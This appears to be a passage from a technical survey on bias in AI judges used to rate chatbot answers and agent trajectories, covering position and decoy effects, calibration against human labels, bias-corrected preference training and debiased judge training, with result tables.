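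The second approach is to show the judge two versions of the same content, one terse and one elaborate. Because the versions are equal in quality, quality cancels out, and averaging the log-odds over both orders leaves c. With this design, the verdicts of four open models did contain information about c, and the amount grew with the number of answers.

For trajectories, a researcher could rewrite the agent's messages and leave its actions unchanged. The two versions would have to be equally good, which is hard to guarantee. For example, if the longer final report admits to an unapproved deletion and the shorter one doesn't, the judge's preference for the longer report may be reasonable.

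### Where decoy effects fall

A decoy effect should be possible to estimate, because a researcher can change the third trajectory while keeping A and B the same. This is an inference from the argument about order, though Rajput and colleagues and Bakshi and colleagues measured shifts in much this way with labels and chatbot answers. In the same notation,

log-odds of A over B in menu M = (s_A − s_B) + m(M)

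where m(M) is the shift caused by the rest of the menu. Comparing two menus that both contain A and B gives the difference between their shifts.

Averaging the judge's results over a pair's two orders removes an additive slot bias, but there is no equivalent neutral average for menus, the sets of trajectories shown together. The researcher has to choose a baseline, such as A and B alone or A and B with a placebo, and the choice matters if the third trajectory carries real information.

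The menus shown to the judge also have to vary. If A always appears beside a run that it dominates, perhaps because the same habit produces both, the decoy's effect can't be distinguished from A's quality, just as a judge's preference for length can't be. A developer who always shows the judge the full group of rollouts would have this problem. Leaving out some rollouts at random would fix it but require more calls. A group of eight has 28 pairs, each with six possible third runs, so estimating all 168 shifts separately would be impractical. A simpler model might use a single number for attraction, applied whenever the third run clearly loses to one member of the pair but not to the other.

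### Calibrating several judges to people

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) first removes slot bias from several judges, then uses a small number of human comparisons to adjust what the judges have in common. It compares whole chatbots, not individual answers. It fits the additive model of slot bias to each judge separately, so each judge has its own scores and b.

The method can estimate b, the bonus for coming first, without showing the judge every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The scores cancel around the loop, so the three log-odds add up to 3b. Any loop with an odd number of comparisons also determines b. But if a new agent's runs always come first and an old agent's second, every loop alternates between the two agents, and b cancels along with the scores. The fit then can't separate b from the new agent's quality.

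Showing each pair only once also makes it possible to mistake a real cycle for slot bias, because the fit relies on the product rule. Showing pairs in both orders avoids this.

In the simplest version of the next step, Cai and colleagues combine the judges' corrected scores into one shared list, μ, and assume that human scores are a multiple of it:

human score of item i = h × μ_i

The human comparisons are then needed to estimate only one number, h. With 20 chatbots, using human comparisons alone would mean estimating 19 numbers. If the assumption is true, the expected excess prediction loss from n human comparisons falls from about 19/(2n) to 1/(2n). However, h can only stretch, shrink or reverse the judges' shared ranking and can't otherwise change the order, so a mistake that all the judges share would remain.

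The adaptive version therefore lets the human comparisons change the shared list itself. It minimises

(prediction loss on human comparisons) + λ × (prediction loss on judges' comparisons)

and chooses λ by estimating how well each fit would predict a human comparison that it hadn't seen. A large λ keeps the result close to the judges, and a small one lets the human data dominate.

Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges on three benchmarks with 5, 6 and 20 chatbots. When they kept one order for 95% of comparisons, a method that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices. Their own method, DIAL, stayed stable, even when they added eight artificial judges that chose purely by position. On the largest benchmark, it took at least 800 human comparisons to reliably compute a ranking from those comparisons alone, while DIAL agreed well with the held-out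 human ranking using fewer. A rival method, which ranks the chatbots from human comparisons and then calibrates the judges' corrected scores to that ranking, did about as well where it could run. The main benefit may therefore come from combining human and AI judgments rather than from DIAL's particular way of combining them.

This would be difficult to apply to agent training. A chatbot on a leaderboard appears in thousands of comparisons, but each rollout in a training group is new, and no person has compared it with anything. Only the estimates of slot bias and of how judges' verdicts generally relate to people's could carry over to new rollouts.

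### Correcting labels inside the training loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct the training loss instead of the scores. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. The developer has many pairs labelled by an AI judge and a few labelled by people, and asks the judge to label the human pairs too. The corrected loss is

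(average loss on AI-labelled pairs) − (average over human-labelled pairs of w × [loss with AI label − loss with human label])

The second part estimates how far the judge's labels distort the loss. The weight w adjusts for the two sets of pairs coming from different sources. If few of the human-labelled pairs contain runs with deletions, for instance, those pairs will count for more.

Correcting a judge's average bias with human labels can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone if the judge makes many errors in both directions. Suppose a judge prefers the longer run in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, which people also labeled, the judge again prefers the longer run 70% of the time, but people prefer it 55% of the time. Subtracting this 15-point gap from the judge's 70% on the large set gives a corrected estimate of 55%. If the judge and people disagree on 15%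 of pairs, always in the same direction, this estimate is as precise as one from about 900 human labels. If they disagree on 35% of pairs, with the same net gap of 15 points, it is less precise than an estimate from the 500 human labels alone.

Xia and colleagues deliberately biased the AI labels in a different way for each of three tasks. The biased labels agreed with reliable labels on only 63 to 67% of pairs. By default, a fifth of the training pairs had reliable labels. The table gives the trained models' win rates.

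| Planted bias | Task | DPO on mixed labels | Corrected DPO | DPO on reliable labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the first answer in close cases | Film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Favours longer answers | Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Favours its own style | Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed 29% to 55% of the gap to a model trained entirely on reliable labels. But the "reliable" labels came from other models, and for summaries and dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied both those labels and the win rates in the table. With GPT-6 Luna as an independent judge, the gains on these two tasks were 2.2 and 1.6 points, and the second is within the margin of error. Each result also comes from a single trained model, and the main comparisons don't include a model trained only on the reliable fifth of the labels. Swapping the order of the answers would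 have been an easier remedy for the first bias, since it needs no reliable labels.

A second method in the same paper estimates win rates directly, so it doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model, but its results were less consistent. On summaries, it scored 4.3 points above its baseline with Claude Haiku 5.5 as the judge and 0.6 points below it with GPT-6 Luna. An extended version did better with both judges, but its default setting also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the original model, so the correction may not explain the whole improvement.

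### Training the judge

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains judges by reinforcement learning on comparisons with a known right answer, using rewards intended to encourage reasoning and reduce bias. The trained judge outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini, and on some benchmarks it also beat the larger DeepSeek-R1. It learned to outline criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the answers it was comparing.

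A reward of this kind can require the right verdict in both orders, so that a judge that always picks the first slot earns nothing. On pairs the judge can't tell apart, guessing independently in each order earns the reward 25% of the time, while always picking the longer answer earns it 50% of the time, even if length has nothing to do with quality. Training on this reward could therefore replace a slot bias with a bias toward some surface feature. This possibility is inferred from the arithmetic and has not been observed.

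Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, train a judge in three stages. It first learns to follow an explicit rubric. It then learns from pairs of judgments, one biased by features such as order, length and formatting and the other unaffected by them. The last stage rewards agreement between the judge's pointwise scores and its pairwise verdicts. For the largest version, agreement with human labels rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Leaving out the second stage, which targets bias, reduced agreement by only 1.1 points. Pointwise and pairwise judgments matched in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6%. Yang and colleagues do not report flip rates before and after training, so we don't know how much, if at all, order bias fell.

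In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure bias and accuracy separately. They take human-labelled pairs of answers and make the worse answer more tempting, for example by adding citations or a confident tone. They measure bias as the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong. To reduce this bias, they train judges on worse answers with such features. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, including a version trained the same way but without the tempting answers.

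| | Untrained | Ordinary training | Training against bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts that the added feature overturns | 26.9% | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Accuracy on original pairs | 71.8% | 73.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy on altered pairs | 61.4% | 64.9% | 77.4% |
| Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test | 37.1% | 53.4% | 49.7% |

Training against bias roughly halved the bias that remained after ordinary training, but lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points on the original pairs and JudgeBench. Training on more of the tempting answers tended to lower accuracy further on general tests. The overall bias figure covers twelve biases, and Zhou and colleagues don't report position bias separately after training. Their position test only moves the better answer from first to second, so it would mostly miss a bias towards the second slot.

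The trained judge scored 5.3 points higher on altered pairs than on the originals, which may be a sign of overcorrection. The tempting features in the training data belonged to worse answers, so the judge could have learned to count a citation or a confident tone against an answer. Testing it on pairs where the better answer has these features would show whether it did.

### Can a consistent judge be consistently wrong?

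Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence in *ELSPR*. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers to AlpacaEval questions in both orders and used its verdicts to train a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, they identified groups of answers linked by cycles in the verdicts, ranked the answers in each group by number of wins, and deleted the verdicts that contradicted the ranking, which left about 80% of the data.

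Their measure of intransitivity is the share of answers that belong to such a tangle. Verdicts that flip with the order of the answers count as ties, which can help connect a tangle, so the percentages are far higher than the share of trios that form a cycle. The table shows averages over five training sets for the two small judges.

| Judge | Answers in a tangle | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
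| Qwen2.5-Max, the source of the labels | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on all verdicts | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on filtered verdicts | 50.5% | 67.1% |

Filtering the training data reduced intransitivity by 13.8 points but raised agreement with people by only 0.6 points, or about 15 of the 2,500 human labels. For one training set, intransitivity fell by 15.6 points and agreement didn't change. The judge trained on filtered data was much more consistent than Qwen2.5-Max but agreed with people slightly less often. Deleting a random fifth of the data had little effect on intransitivity, so the filter did find the verdicts that cause it. But most of those verdicts seem to have had little effect on whether the judge agreed with people.

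The objection therefore holds for transitivity, and Xu and colleagues' tests of fifteen judges support its other half. Claude Opus 4.8 strongly favored one slot but still found every correct answer after judging each pair in both orders. A developer should report accuracy alongside any consistency measure, preferably on pairs where the better run lacks the features judges tend to like.

### Trajectories and larger menus

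Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods on agent trajectories or on sets of three or more options. Xia and colleagues leave multi-turn dialogue and long tasks for later work, and Yu and colleagues used only single-turn answers.

The correction by Xia and colleagues could in principle reduce decoy effects if people labelled some of the same trajectories. The method treats human labels as the truth, but people show attraction effects too, at least when the options have numbers attached. So the labellers should compare A and B as a pair, even if the judge ranks a whole group.

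A developer could also train a judge to make the same choice between A and B whether or not a decoy is present. The possible overcorrection in Zhou and colleagues' work suggests that the training decoys should favor the better run about as often as the worse one. If they always made the worse run look better, the judge might learn to mark down any run that clearly beats another. In the file-tidying example, the training set would need about as many decoys that resemble B as decoys that resemble A, the run with the deletion.
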